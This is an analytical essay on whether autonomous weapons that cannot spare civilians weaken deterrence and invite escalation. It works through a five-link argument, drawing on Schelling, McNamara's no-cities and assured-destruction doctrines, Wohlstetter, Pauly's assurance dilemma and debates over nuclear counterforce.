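# Do Autonomous Weapons That Cannot Spare Civilians Weaken Deterrence and Invite Escalation?

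## The terms and the claim

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Investigators who examined the wreckage believe an operator sent the drone to the station and its onboard software then picked the final target, according to Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation (*NYT*, 2026).

To deter an enemy is to persuade it to hold back, and states usually try to do this with threats. A threat gives the enemy a choice between holding back unharmed and crossing a line and suffering for it. Autonomous weapons that cannot spare civilians may undermine that choice, because they kill civilians even when their government holds back. The worry is that a government with nothing to gain from restraint will abandon it.

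### Autonomous weapons and discrimination

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describes how such a weapon works. A person switches it on, its sensors detect something such as heat, shape or movement, and it strikes if the reading matches a general "target profile", for example the outline and speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Land mines qualify, and so does a ship's gun in the mode that shoots down incoming missiles before the crew could react. The user does not know whom or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

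Many of the drones flying over Ukraine fall just short of the definition, because the ICRC leaves out weapons that merely lock on to a target a person has already chosen. These drones have terminal guidance, which means an operator picks the target and onboard software steers the drone to it over the last stretch of flight, often after the radio link is lost. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026 this was the only way either army used machine vision on a large scale. When one of these drones kills a civilian, the question is, as usual, what the operator was aiming at.

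Discrimination is a weapon's ability, as used, to hit military targets and spare civilians. (Lawyers call the duty to do so distinction.) It depends on the setting as well as the sensors. The ICRC compares a weapon that reacts to an enemy submarine's signature, and that a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one that looks for utility trucks carrying soldiers and could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The two weapons might have equally good sensors. A poorly discriminating weapon is one that cannot reliably spare civilians in the setting where it is used, whatever the user intends, so the same machine can be acceptable in mid-ocean but not in a suburb. Experts disagree about how well software can discriminate in the harder settings. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, record both the hope that machines without fear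 or stress will discriminate better than soldiers do and the objection that they cannot tell civilians from combatants and will not be able to for the foreseeable future.

### Deterrence, assurance and restraint

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an action by threatening harm in return, as when a state vows to bomb an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial means preventing it by threatening to make it fail, as when a state packs its border with anti-tank weapons. Civilian deaths matter mostly to deterrence by punishment, because anti-tank weapons can stop an invading column whether or not its commanders expect their families to be spared.

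Deterrence by punishment also requires assurance, the promise implied in every coercive threat that the harm will not come if the other side complies. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account in the 1960s. In *The Art of Commitment*, he writes that "One more step and I shoot" deters only because it carries the unspoken promise not to shoot someone who stops. He also gives the example of a parent who hints at anger to come if the children misbehave, and who loses all leverage when one child tells another that "Daddy's mad already".

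Assurance can fail for reasons unrelated to civilians. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) includes a fictional crisis in which American autonomous submarines lose contact with headquarters and sink a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire, and China breaks off the talks. The submarines discriminated perfectly, hitting a warship as their orders required, but nobody could call them back. Poor discrimination and the inability to recall a weapon both undermine a promise to stop, and better cameras would fix only the poor discrimination.

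Restraint means choosing not to use violence that one could use, as when an air force that could reach a city bombs only the airfield outside it. One side's restraint in a war often depends on the other's. Intrawar deterrence is the effort to keep an enemy from worse acts after fighting has begun. For example, two armies that both hold poison gas may fight for years without releasing it, each because of what the other would do in reply. Assurance is harder to convey during a war than in peacetime because people are already dying, and the enemy has to see a difference between the harm it suffers now and the harm it would suffer by going further. Unintended civilian deaths from a weapon that distinguishes poorly between civilians and combatants make that difference harder to see.

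### Crisis stability and escalation

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first or quickly. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an essay on an earlier Schelling book, illustrates its absence with a duel between two gunslingers. Whoever shoots second probably dies, so each must fire if he merely suspects that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects him of being about to. Two nuclear powers that can each absorb a first strike and still retaliate have no such reason to hurry. Altmann and Sauer use a Cold War definition from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, under which a weapon is destabilising if it adds to the reasons to attack before anyone has had time to gather reliable information.

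Escalation is a rise in the scale or kind of violence, and it can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent. Germany escalated deliberately in February 1917, when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning in the hope of starving Britain out of the war. Accidental escalation follows from something nobody ordered, as in August 1940, when German crews bombed London by mistake and Britain answered with a raid on Berlin. Escalation is inadvertent when a government does what it meant to do but crosses a line it did not see. In 1995, for example, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, and Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

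Autonomous weapons fit these categories awkwardly. A commander who launches one over a town intends the launch but not the particular death that follows, so the death looks accidental to headquarters. If everyone involved knew the weapon made such mistakes, "inadvertent" is the better word, because the decision to launch crossed the line.

### The weapon, the careless user and the user who aims at civilians

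Civilians may die because the weapon could not distinguish them from combatants, because its user did not care to, or because its user was targeting them. Writers on autonomous weapons often conflate these cases, which the laws of war treat separately.

The law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, a narrow category. In the normal circumstances of their use, a user cannot direct these weapons at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects. The ICRC includes systems whose behaviour the user cannot understand or predict, such as some that go on learning after activation. A weapon outside this category can still discriminate poorly in a given street. Carelessness is a fault in the attack rather than in the weapon, as in the ICRC's example of a commander who activates a system meant for troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could well trigger it. Deliberately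 attacking civilians requires no technical failure, since an accurate missile can hit a market as easily as a barracks.

A single strike can involve more than one of these. Somebody decided to send the Zaporizhzhia drone to a petrol station in a city. Its software reportedly looked for propane tanks, and it blew up short of them after failing to get round a building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

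Counterintuitively, a government that bombs civilians on purpose can have more to offer in bargaining than one whose weapon kills them by mistake. It can offer to stop, and the offer is believable to the extent that it controlled the bombing. When the killing is a mistake, the government can offer only to be more careful, which the weapon may not allow. Its one solid assurance is to keep the weapon away from towns, and the enemy knows that this would be a hard promise for an army that has come to depend on it.

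### The claim, link by link

The claim that such weapons weaken deterrence and invite escalation is a chain of five propositions:

1. The weapon cannot reliably spare civilians in the setting where its user employs it.
2. The adversary believes this.
3. The adversary reads the deaths as intended, or concludes that its own restraint buys nothing.
4. The adversary drops that restraint.
5. Violence rises, or deterrence weakens.

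Each of the claim's five links can hold while the next one fails. If each link had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is only an illustration, but a claim with this many links needs support for each one.

What the adversary believes about the weapon matters more than what the weapon can do, and the two may differ. A fairly accurate drone may be blamed for every explosion in a city, and a very inaccurate one may harm few people because the towns near the front are empty. So the chain can start at the second link, with a reputation that the weapon does not deserve.

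An adversary can reach the third link by two routes, which call for different remedies. If it thinks the deaths were intended, it has a grievance that a credible technical explanation might soften. If it has calculated that it gains nothing from restraint, an explanation won't help and may make things worse, because anyone who blames a machine's mistake also admits that the machine will make more. Schelling gives a reason to doubt that intent matters much. He writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a country usually bombs the cities of an enemy that has bombed its own, if it can, whether the enemy did so "by design or by carelessness".

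The fourth link assumes that the adversary was holding back as its half of a bargain. Armies also spare cities because the law requires it, because allies are watching, or because they would rather use scarce missiles on the enemy's army. An adversary with those reasons may keep holding back even if it concludes that its restraint gains nothing from the enemy. The fifth link depends on what weapons the adversary has, since a government that drops its restraint but has few missiles left changes little. A rise in violence within a war also differs from the start of a new one. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* holds that truly inadvertent wars are rare, even though provocative incidents can escalate a crisis. That is a stronger objection to the idea that a stray drone might start a war than to the idea that a thousand drones might make an existing war worse.

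The claim covers only poorly discriminating weapons that are already in use among people who cannot get away from them, because these are the weapons that threaten assurance. A nuclear missile is among the least discriminating weapons, but it carries a clear assurance because it harms nobody while it stays in its silo. A marked minefield kills civilians and soldiers alike, but only those who enter it.

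### The rival claims

Three arguments pull the other way.

- Indiscriminate threats deter better, because the prospect of losing whole cities frightens a government more than the prospect of losing soldiers.
- Accurate weapons make war likelier, because leaders who expect few civilian deaths have less reason to avoid fighting.
- Machine error offers a way out of a crisis, because a government that can blame a malfunction, its own or its enemy's, need not retaliate.

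These arguments challenge different points. The argument about threats is strongest for weapons held in reserve, so it can hold for missiles in silos while the five-link claim holds for drones over a city. The argument about accuracy could be true even if all five links hold. In that case, better discrimination would make wars less brutal but more frequent, and someone would have to weigh the reduced brutality against the additional wars.

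The argument about machine error directly challenges the third link. In Leys's example, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet in Turkish airspace. Moscow suspects a fault in the targeting software, and Washington, under pressure from Turkey to strike back, uses that doubt as a reason not to. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes, but concedes that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway. The scenario involves one incident and a third party that badly wants peace. The excuse is less convincing after the hundredth incident in the middle of a war.

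### Which evidence bears on which link

No one kind of evidence runs the length of the chain.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon cannot reliably spare civilians | Wreckage, strike records and casualty counts from the drone wars of the 2020s | Investigators often cannot establish whether a person or software picked the target |
| The adversary believes this | Surveys; statements by governments under attack | Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate |
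| It sees intent, or sees no return on its restraint | Nuclear strategy; survey experiments on blame; records of past bombing campaigns | Strategy supplies arguments more than observations |
| It drops its restraint | Historical cases; wargames; responses to drone strikes | Wargame players have no cities of their own at stake |
| Violence rises, or deterrence weakens | Statistical studies of indiscriminate violence; scholarship on autonomous weapons | Many of the studies concern rebels, and much of the scholarship consists of scenarios |

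Leys acknowledges the last weakness, that in 2018 there was no historical record of how autonomous weapons affect crises, so the choice was to make educated guesses or wait. The drone wars have since begun to provide that record, mainly for the first link. Most of the evidence for the later links still comes from bombs and shells that people aimed. It applies to autonomous weapons only if governments react to civilian deaths in much the same way whether a person or a machine picked the target.

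## Nuclear strategy: the case for sparing cities

Nuclear strategists have long worried about the third link in the chain, where an adversary concludes that its own restraint gains it nothing. By the early 1960s the United States could have destroyed much of the Soviet Union within hours. Some American strategists concluded, for reasons that had little to do with mercy, that in a war the United States should spare Soviet cities for as long as possible.

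### The city as a hostage

Schelling opens *Arms and Influence* (1966) by separating brute force from coercion. An army uses brute force when it takes what it wants regardless of the enemy's wishes. It coerces when it hurts the enemy, or threatens to, so that the enemy will choose to give way. Schelling illustrates the difference with Genghis Khan, who at first killed the people he defeated because the living might be dangerous. Later he kept captive women, children and old men alive so that he could drive them ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance.

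Coercion of this kind works only if the violence is, in Schelling's phrase, "avoidable by accommodation". The victim has to know what would prevent the harm and be able to do it. Schelling writes that someone who faces certain death has no choice to make. A destroyed city therefore has no bargaining value, because its government cannot save it by giving way. Schelling argues that even at Hiroshima, the political target was the survivors in Tokyo. He also cites Lord Portal, an air force commander, on Britain's use of bombers against rebellious tribes between the wars. Portal thought the British had to offer the tribe an alternative and tell it in the plainest terms what that was.

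For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do as it pleased with the enemy's people. Missiles can fly over armies, so each side can kill the other's civilians without winning first. Schelling therefore concluded that any restraint would have to come during the war, while both sides still had cities to lose.

He found a precedent in Thucydides. In a later chapter of the book, excerpted at length in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic, noisy* (2026), he quotes King Archidamus of Sparta, who advised treating the enemy's land as a hostage that became more valuable the better it was looked after. Archidamus also warned that people driven to desperation are much harder to deal with.

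### The no-cities doctrine

A version of this reasoning became American policy in June 1962. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, a speech to University of Michigan graduates, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara (1962) announced that the main American targets in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces rather than its civilians. The United States would also keep enough weapons in reserve, even after a massive surprise attack, to destroy the enemy's society "if driven to it". An enemy who understood this would have a very strong reason to spare American cities.

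Strategists call attacks on an enemy's military forces counterforce, and attacks on its cities and population countervalue. McNamara's policy was nicknamed both "counterforce" and "no-cities", but in the chapter on Isegoria, Schelling insists that these are separate ideas and that a government could adopt either without the other. A government attacks the enemy's missiles so that they cannot hit its own cities. It spares the enemy's cities so that it can still threaten to destroy them. The argument for sparing cities was that if the United States could destroy a city 12 or 48 hours later with no real military disadvantage, destroying it at once would give up the main thing it had to bargain with.

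A bargain to spare cities also requires central control. McNamara wanted one centrally controlled campaign with centrally controlled reserves, and he warned America's allies against small independent nuclear forces aimed at cities. He thought such forces were too weak to deter and likely to tempt the enemy into destroying them first. They would also have undermined the bargain, because a Soviet leader who spared New York to protect Moscow would gain little if France could still destroy Moscow.

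Schelling thought the policy sensible but disagreed with McNamara that it was much like ordinary warfare. He pointed out that armies in the world wars attacked each other first because they could do nothing decisive to the enemy's people until they had won. McNamara was proposing that two governments able to kill each other's civilians at any moment should each refrain because the other did, and no army had a tradition of doing that.

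### Threats that nobody would carry out

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had advised McNamara's Pentagon, argued for sparing civilians on different grounds. His 1983 essay *Bishops, Statesmen, and Other Strategists on the Bombing of Innocents*, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), replied to America's Catholic bishops. The bishops condemned any use of nuclear weapons against civilians but would have let the United States keep the weapons as a deterrent until the world disarmed.

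Wohlstetter thought this hopeless, because people weigh the likelihood of a harm as well as its size. He asked his readers to imagine a Soviet invasion of Norway's thinly populated far north, with nuclear strikes on a few military targets there. Nobody would expect an American president to respond by killing 100 million Soviet civilians when about as many Americans or Europeans would die in return. A threat against the invading forces would frighten the Soviets less if they believed both threats equally, but they would find it more believable than a threat against their cities.

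Five years later he and Fred Iklé chaired the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, a government panel whose members included Henry Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski. Its report, *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), generalized the argument, concluding that the United States could not rely on threats "expected to provoke our own annihilation if carried out". The commission argued that the public would not support such a strategy in peacetime and that the strategy might collapse in a crisis. It still wanted enough surviving weapons to punish an all-out nuclear attack, but it wanted precise weapons for responding to anything less.

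In the late 1950s planners expected ballistic missiles to miss by 12,000 to 30,000 feet. By 1983, according to Wohlstetter, some cruise missiles missed by about 200 feet. The distance at which a blast destroys a hardened target grows only with the cube root of the energy released, so a missile that lands ten times closer needs about a thousandth of the explosive energy. He estimated that destroying a typical land target with the missiles of the 1950s would have endangered everyone across roughly 1,000 square miles. A cruise missile with a small nuclear warhead could confine the lethal area to less than one square mile, and one with a non-nuclear warhead and better guidance could confine it to about a thousandth of a square mile.

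Much of this reasoning does not carry over to autonomous weapons. Wohlstetter objected that carrying out threats against cities would be suicidal. A government that sends cheap drones over a town usually runs no such risk, so its enemy can easily believe the threat. The commission also wanted precise weapons largely for deterrence by denial, to stop an invading army, and assurance matters less for that purpose. Precision in the 1980s meant hitting a known, fixed point, whereas an autonomous weapon's software also selects the target. Better guidance can help the weapon hit the vehicle its software selected, but it does not prevent the software from mistaking a bus for a military vehicle.

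Wohlstetter and Schelling also disagreed about holding cities hostage. Wohlstetter thought McNamara's reserve threat against Soviet cities unnecessary, because Soviet leaders cared at least as much about their army and their grip on power as about their citizens. His evidence included the grain the government exported in 1933 while millions of Ukrainian peasants starved. He disliked the word "countervalue" because it implied that the Soviets valued only their civilians. If he was right about a regime, then sparing its civilians preserves less leverage over it than Schelling supposed, and killing them by mistake does less to weaken deterrence. Schelling himself allows that bombing affects leaders and citizens differently. He writes that the bombs of 1940 were pure violence against Londoners, but to Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency, because they made people late for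 work or afraid to go. Fear of a few casualties was not going to change Churchill's decisions. The claim that careless weapons weaken deterrence is therefore strongest when the adversary is a government that cares about its civilians' deaths, whether out of conviction or because voters can remove it.

### Punishment whatever the target does

Schelling treated assurance as the other half of a threat, but most later scholars concentrated on making threats believable. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) puts assurance at the centre. American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31% of the time, depending on the estimate, although the United States is usually much stronger than the country it threatens. Pauly attributes this partly to governments refusing to give way when they expect to be punished anyway.

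He calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. The steps a government takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise to hold off less believable. Troops massed on a border show that the threat is serious, but they also suggest that the invasion will come whatever the other side does.

A government may be lying when it offers to hold off, but Pauly's more interesting cases are those in which it means the offer and loses control. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms with the British garrison of Fort William Henry, but his Native allies, who had fought for plunder and now stood to lose it, attacked the British as they left. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, adds the example of Rotterdam in 1940, where a German commander threatened to bomb the city and prepared the raid to make the threat convincing. As the city surrendered,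 his order to call off the bombers reached the air base too late, and they dropped 60 tons of bombs.

Belief in the promise can matter even after the threat has been carried out. In 2017 the WannaCry attackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. After a week, about 300 had paid. Many victims doubted, correctly, that paying would unlock their files. Distrust was probably not the only reason so few paid, since some victims presumably had backups.

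Pauly's main evidence comes from American-led efforts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear weapons programmes. These were long negotiations over sanctions and possible air strikes, which are very different from incidents involving stray drones. They were also cases of compellence, which means using threats to make someone act rather than to stop them acting. Pauly expects assurance to be harder in such cases, because the threatener has often already begun inflicting pain and must promise to stop. Intrawar deterrence has the same difficulty, so his findings probably apply better to a war in progress than to peacetime deterrence.

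Pauly doesn't claim that an assurance must be perfect. He sees giving way as always a gamble, and thinks a government will accept a larger risk of being punished anyway if the punishment for defiance is severe enough. This is an important limit on the five-link claim, because an adversary might tolerate many deaths from errant drones to avoid something far worse.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that whether others believe an assurance depends on the threatener's power and on its reputation for restraint. If a general promises to keep drones away from a town and his drones then hit it, others will find his next promise harder to believe, even if he meant the first one.

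### Applying the argument to a weapon that cannot spare civilians

Suppose country A uses autonomous drones near B's towns, and B has missiles that could reach A's towns but has held them back. B's leaders have to compare two futures. Let *R* be the harm they expect their civilians to suffer if B keeps holding back, *E* the harm they expect if B attacks A's towns, and *G* whatever B would gain from attacking, measured on the same scale. Setting aside law, conscience and allies, B has a reason to hold back as long as

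*E* − *R* > *G*.

If A's weapons discriminate well, *R* is small, and A's leverage is the gap between *R* and *E*. Now A switches to a drone that cannot tell an army truck from a bus. The drone kills some of B's civilians every week, so *R* rises. If *E* stays the same, the gap narrows. Once the gap is smaller than *G*, B no longer has this kind of reason to spare A's towns.

But if the drones would keep making the same mistakes after B attacked, and A could also attack cities deliberately, *E* rises by as much as *R* and the gap stays the same, so the accidents do not cancel the threat. The gap closes when A has little left to add, either because the drones already over B's towns are most of its arsenal or because the accidents kill nearly as many people as a deliberate campaign would. This is Schelling's point about reserves. A country with error-prone drones keeps most of its leverage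 if it also has a large missile force. If it instead launches every drone it can build, every night, it has no further attacks to withhold.

*R* and *E* are both estimates made by B's leaders, who cannot observe the drone's error rate. They see explosions, wreckage and A's public statements, and from these they try to work out whether their own actions affect what happens to their towns. Schelling allows for this when he writes of violence that the victim "believes can be withheld". If A's drones stay near the front, and strikes on the towns behind it stop whenever B holds its fire, B may well trust A to stop, even if the drones are poor at recognising targets. If homes burn whatever B does, B will conclude that A cannot or will not stop. This can happen even when the drones are rather good at recognising targets, because with enough launches a low error rate still produces a strike on somebody's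 home every night.

Mistaken beliefs can do the same damage. If B's leaders overestimate the precision of A's drones, they will take each hit on a home as deliberate and decide that A has already abandoned restraint. So a reputation for accuracy helps a government when its weapons work, but makes its accidents look intentional.

Autonomy worsens Pauly's dilemma. Commanders may want a weapon that keeps flying after jamming cuts the radio link, and such a weapon makes their threat more believable. But no one can then call it off, which leaves them in the position of the German commander at Rotterdam. Schelling described the same choice for nuclear forces, between making retaliation as automatic as possible and keeping deliberate control over it, and McNamara chose control.

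Geographic limits can restore some of the lost assurance. In his conclusion, Pauly describes an ideal threat as one that becomes harmless once the target complies, for instance because retreat takes the target out of range. A drone that works only within a fixed strip of the front comes fairly close to this, as a marked minefield does, but a drone that hunts for vehicles in a city gives residents no such way out. Pauly expects people who live under a permanent prospect of attack to react desperately. He mentions drone warfare as an example, but this is a prediction from his theory that he had not tested on a drone war.

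### Objections to the bargain

Soviet leaders scorned the idea of a restrained nuclear war. In the chapter posted on Isegoria, Schelling replies that they lost nothing by scorning it in peacetime. They could ridicule American strategy and threaten massive retaliation, then change their minds on the brink of war, as he was sure they would. His prediction was a guess, and fortunately it has never been tested.

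Some analysts raised a harder problem, that the doctrine suited the stronger side but depended on the weaker side's cooperation. If both fire only at each other's missiles, the side with fewer runs out first and can no longer threaten cities, so it has a strong reason to use that threat early. The same problem arises in a conventional war if one side has precise missiles and the other has weapons that can only hit something the size of a city. By promising to spare towns, the first side would give up very little, while the second would give up most of its ability to hurt its enemy and would probably want something substantial in return.

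Military targets are often close to people. The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy acknowledged that many of the American targets in an all-out Soviet attack were in or near cities. Wohlstetter discusses a 1979 calculation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in which 80 one-megaton warheads aimed at American oil refineries would have killed about 5 million people. He objected that the analysts had not tried to limit casualties, and that other important targets, such as ships and satellites, are far from civilians. Both points are fair, but the refineries would still be near people, and no government that had just lost 5 million citizens would believe that its enemy was sparing its cities. Choosing other targets or using weapons that discriminate better reduces this problem, while using a drone that looks for propane tanks in a city makes it worse.

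Schelling himself doubted that an enemy would notice restraint in the middle of a nuclear attack. The bargain works best, he wrote, if enemy leaders know what is happening, control their own forces and can see a pattern in what the attacker hits and avoids. Strikes on their missiles would be noisy and ambiguous, and might destroy the command system needed to reciprocate. The strikes would also hurry them, and they might fire their remaining missiles at cities rather than lose them on the ground.

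Drone wars are slower than nuclear wars, which helps the case for restraint. Schelling asked his readers to imagine a nuclear war in which each side could drop only one bomb a day, and thought the prospect would look very different. A drone war lasts for months or years at something like that pace. Governments have time to count the dead, compare one month with the next and send messages through third countries, so they can see any pattern in the attacks. Poor discrimination hides the pattern, because a government that has quietly stopped aiming at power stations may still hit apartment blocks near them.

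McNamara publicly abandoned the doctrine within a few years, and hardly anyone had liked it. Peace groups accused him of making war acceptable, while hard-liners thought he was making it look less terrible to the Soviets. The French took the doctrine as an attack on their own nuclear force. The West German defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, continued to insist that deterrence required quick nuclear use and massive retaliation. Some scientists feared that being able to destroy Soviet missiles or protect American cities would tempt American leaders to strike first, an early version of the argument that accurate weapons make war more likely.

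After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, McNamara talked instead about assured destruction, the ability to kill 20 to 25% of the Soviet population in reply to an attack. Wohlstetter maintains that McNamara used the figure to resist the Joint Chiefs' budget requests and never stopped planning to strike Soviet forces if war came. Wohlstetter was not neutral, having represented McNamara on the committee that drafted the 1961 decision to end massive retaliation. If he was right, McNamara's public retreat from city-sparing is evidence that the policy was unpopular, but little evidence about whether it would have worked. The retreat also left the United States with a public threat against Soviet civilians and secret plans against Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders deciding whether to spare American cities would have had to go by the public threat.

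## Nuclear strategy: the case that indiscriminate threats deter

Five years after proposing to spare Soviet cities, McNamara (1967) argued in his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence* that peace depended on the ability to destroy them. He defined assured destruction as the ability to do unacceptable damage to any attacker, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. An attacker had to face "the certainty of suicide", by which he meant the death of its society as well as the defeat of its army. US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each. He calculated that 400 of them would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, so the United States could carry out the threat even if four in five never reached their targets.

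Nuclear deterrence does not require weapons that can distinguish military from civilian targets, and that ability might even weaken deterrence. A government that believed it could limit a nuclear war to missiles might hope to win one without losing its own cities. Weapons that cannot spare cities remove that hope, and with it the reason to start a war. They also allow for assurance, because the enemy can avoid a strike by not attacking.

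The damage needed to deter may be much smaller than McNamara's third. In a scenario published in the policy journal American Affairs, forty 300-kiloton Chinese warheads reach American cities in a retaliatory strike. At about 200,000 immediate deaths per city, eight million people would die, or between 2 and 3% of the population. It is hard to name a foreign policy goal for which an American president would accept those losses.

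Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because governments had other reasons to avoid nuclear war and were sometimes lucky. The 2017 confrontation between the United States and North Korea was a harder test than most. As d'Ambruoso points out in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (2021), it involved hot-tempered leaders, a North Korean incentive to fire first and leaked American discussions of a first strike. The crisis still had many of the features the theory predicts, and neither side attacked.

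### Threatening suicide

McNamara insisted that the threat had to be believable as well as terrible, and its credibility was its weak point. Once the Soviets had attacked, killing tens of millions of their civilians would not bring any Americans back. *Deterrence* (Amadae, 2015), a chapter on game theory and American strategy, describes the policy as a promise to do something that would serve no purpose when the time came to do it. Doubt was greatest about Jimmy Carter, whose scruples made it hard to imagine him ordering the killing.

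American planners turned back towards military targets. In January 1974 Richard Nixon approved a directive to prepare limited nuclear strikes, and officials said they no longer targeted the Soviet population as such. In 1980 Jimmy Carter signed another, to prepare for a nuclear war that might last weeks or months. The exemption protected civilians less than it seemed to, because planners still wanted to destroy the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover after a war, and people live near industry. Amadae cites documents from late in Carter's term confirming that civilian populations remained targets.

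The political scientist Robert Jervis became one of the best-known critics of this turn. He linked it to deterrence by denial and counted Wohlstetter among its advocates. Jervis thought counterforce planners were applying the logic of conventional war where it no longer held. An army that wins a conventional battle protects the people behind it, but having more missiles left after a nuclear exchange protects nobody, because the loser needs only a few surviving missiles to destroy the other side's cities. On this view, leaders are cautious because any fighting might end with the loss of their cities, and planning to fight carefully cannot remove that danger, only make them less afraid of it.

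### The usability objection

If leaders hesitate to use nuclear weapons partly because they kill so many civilians, they may be more willing to use one that kills fewer. This became a public controversy in 1977, when Americans learned that their government planned to build neutron bombs, which release more of their energy as radiation and less as blast and heat than other nuclear weapons. NATO could have fired them at Soviet tanks in West Germany, killing the crews while doing less damage to German towns.

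Supporters of the neutron warhead argued that the Soviets would find the threat more believable because NATO would be less reluctant to carry it out. That lower reluctance alarmed opponents, who feared that a general might actually fire a warhead he could use near a friendly town, and that the exchange might then escalate. After protests in Europe, Carter postponed production in April 1978. Ronald Reagan ordered it in 1981, but the United States never stationed the warheads in Europe.

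Similar arguments continue about today's arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* points out that crews can set American bombs and cruise missile warheads to yields as low as 300 tons of TNT, but that nearly all ballistic missile warheads lack this option. A single 200-kiloton explosion in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The government introduced its few low-yield missile warheads to make retaliation more credible, not to spare civilians.

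Some advocates say roughly what the neutron bomb's opponents feared. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, notes that many strategists have thought limited nuclear war could be rational, and therefore attractive in an intense conflict. It adds that the United States and its allies now face several regional crises at once in which precise, low-yield weapons could be used.

History gives the objection only modest support. The United States has owned low-yield nuclear weapons for decades, through several wars that it was losing or failing to win, and no president has used one. Leaders may have refrained because of a taboo against nuclear weapons of any yield. Conventional drones carry no such taboo, so a reputation for sparing civilians might do more to encourage their use.

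### Twenty Chinese silos

In 2009 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American attack on the 20 silos that then held China's fixed long-range missiles, to estimate how much weapon accuracy could affect the death toll. Critics replied in *Second Strike*, an exchange in *Foreign Affairs* (Lodal, Acton and colleagues, 2010).

Lieber and Press thought high-yield strikes would kill millions of civilians. They estimated that accurate low-yield strikes on the same targets would kill fewer than 700 people and have a better than 95% chance of destroying every silo. An accurate warhead can be small, as Wohlstetter had argued, and it can also explode in the air, where the fireball does not suck up the earth that makes most fallout.

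In *The Counterforce Fantasy*, Lodal, a former Pentagon and White House official, did not dispute the arithmetic but thought no president would ever launch such an attack, because finding targets is harder than hitting them. China also had mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, recalled that in 1991 American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a single confirmed kill. He added that an enemy that feared a disarming strike would probably fire more of its weapons at the start.

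Kristensen, McKinzie and Oelrich questioned the model's physics. A small explosion produces a short blast wave, which needs a higher peak pressure to wreck a silo than the 3,000 pounds per square inch in the model. An explosion in the air also passes little of its shock into the ground. They also doubted the logistics. Only bombs and cruise missiles were accurate enough, and America's 20 B-2 bombers would have had to attack in several waves over several hours, by which time some silos would probably be empty.

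Lieber and Press answered that the strike would still kill fewer than 1,000 people if the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch. They also argued that mobile launchers were more vulnerable than the critics allowed, since an attacker needs to know a launcher's position only to within about half a mile to destroy it with a five-kiloton warhead, or to within a few dozen yards with a conventional bomb.

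The critics argued that the low-yield strike might miss a few missiles, and that each of these could destroy an American city, which is also Jervis's point. None of them argued that the strike would kill millions, so they cast more doubt on the strategy than on the casualty estimate. But if they were right about the physics, planners would need larger explosions or explosions nearer the ground, which would raise the death toll.

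Both sides' forces have changed since then. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief by Lieber and Press, puts the chance that one submarine-launched warhead destroys a hardened silo at about 90%, up from 9% in 1985. China has been building hundreds of new silos, which analysts identified in 2021, according to Wieninger's *China's Nuclear Rise* (2025). He thinks its earlier expansion probably reflected a fear that American missile defences could stop a small force. The new silos may not help much. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a CSIS study, models an accurate American strike and finds that it would currently leave none of China's silos intact, and that no more than two or three missiles would survive in 2035. The estimate of 700 deaths was for an attack on 20 silos with low-yield weapons, so it cannot simply be scaled up to these attacks.

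Accuracy therefore reduces the deaths from a given strike but gives the other side more reason to fear one. The Belfer Center brief calls counterforce double-edged because it might deter an enemy from starting or escalating a war, but might also provoke arms races and riskier ways of deploying missiles.

### Leaders with nothing to lose

In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) were mostly worried about a weak country that is losing a conventional war to the United States. Its leaders expect prison or death, and using a nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire may look like their best chance. In peacetime almost anything is better than starting a nuclear war with a superpower, but these leaders face defeat if they don't escalate. Lieber and Press hoped that strong counterforce weapons would persuade them to accept a "golden parachute" instead. Acton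 proposed that the United States promise not to overthrow the regime unless it used nuclear weapons first.

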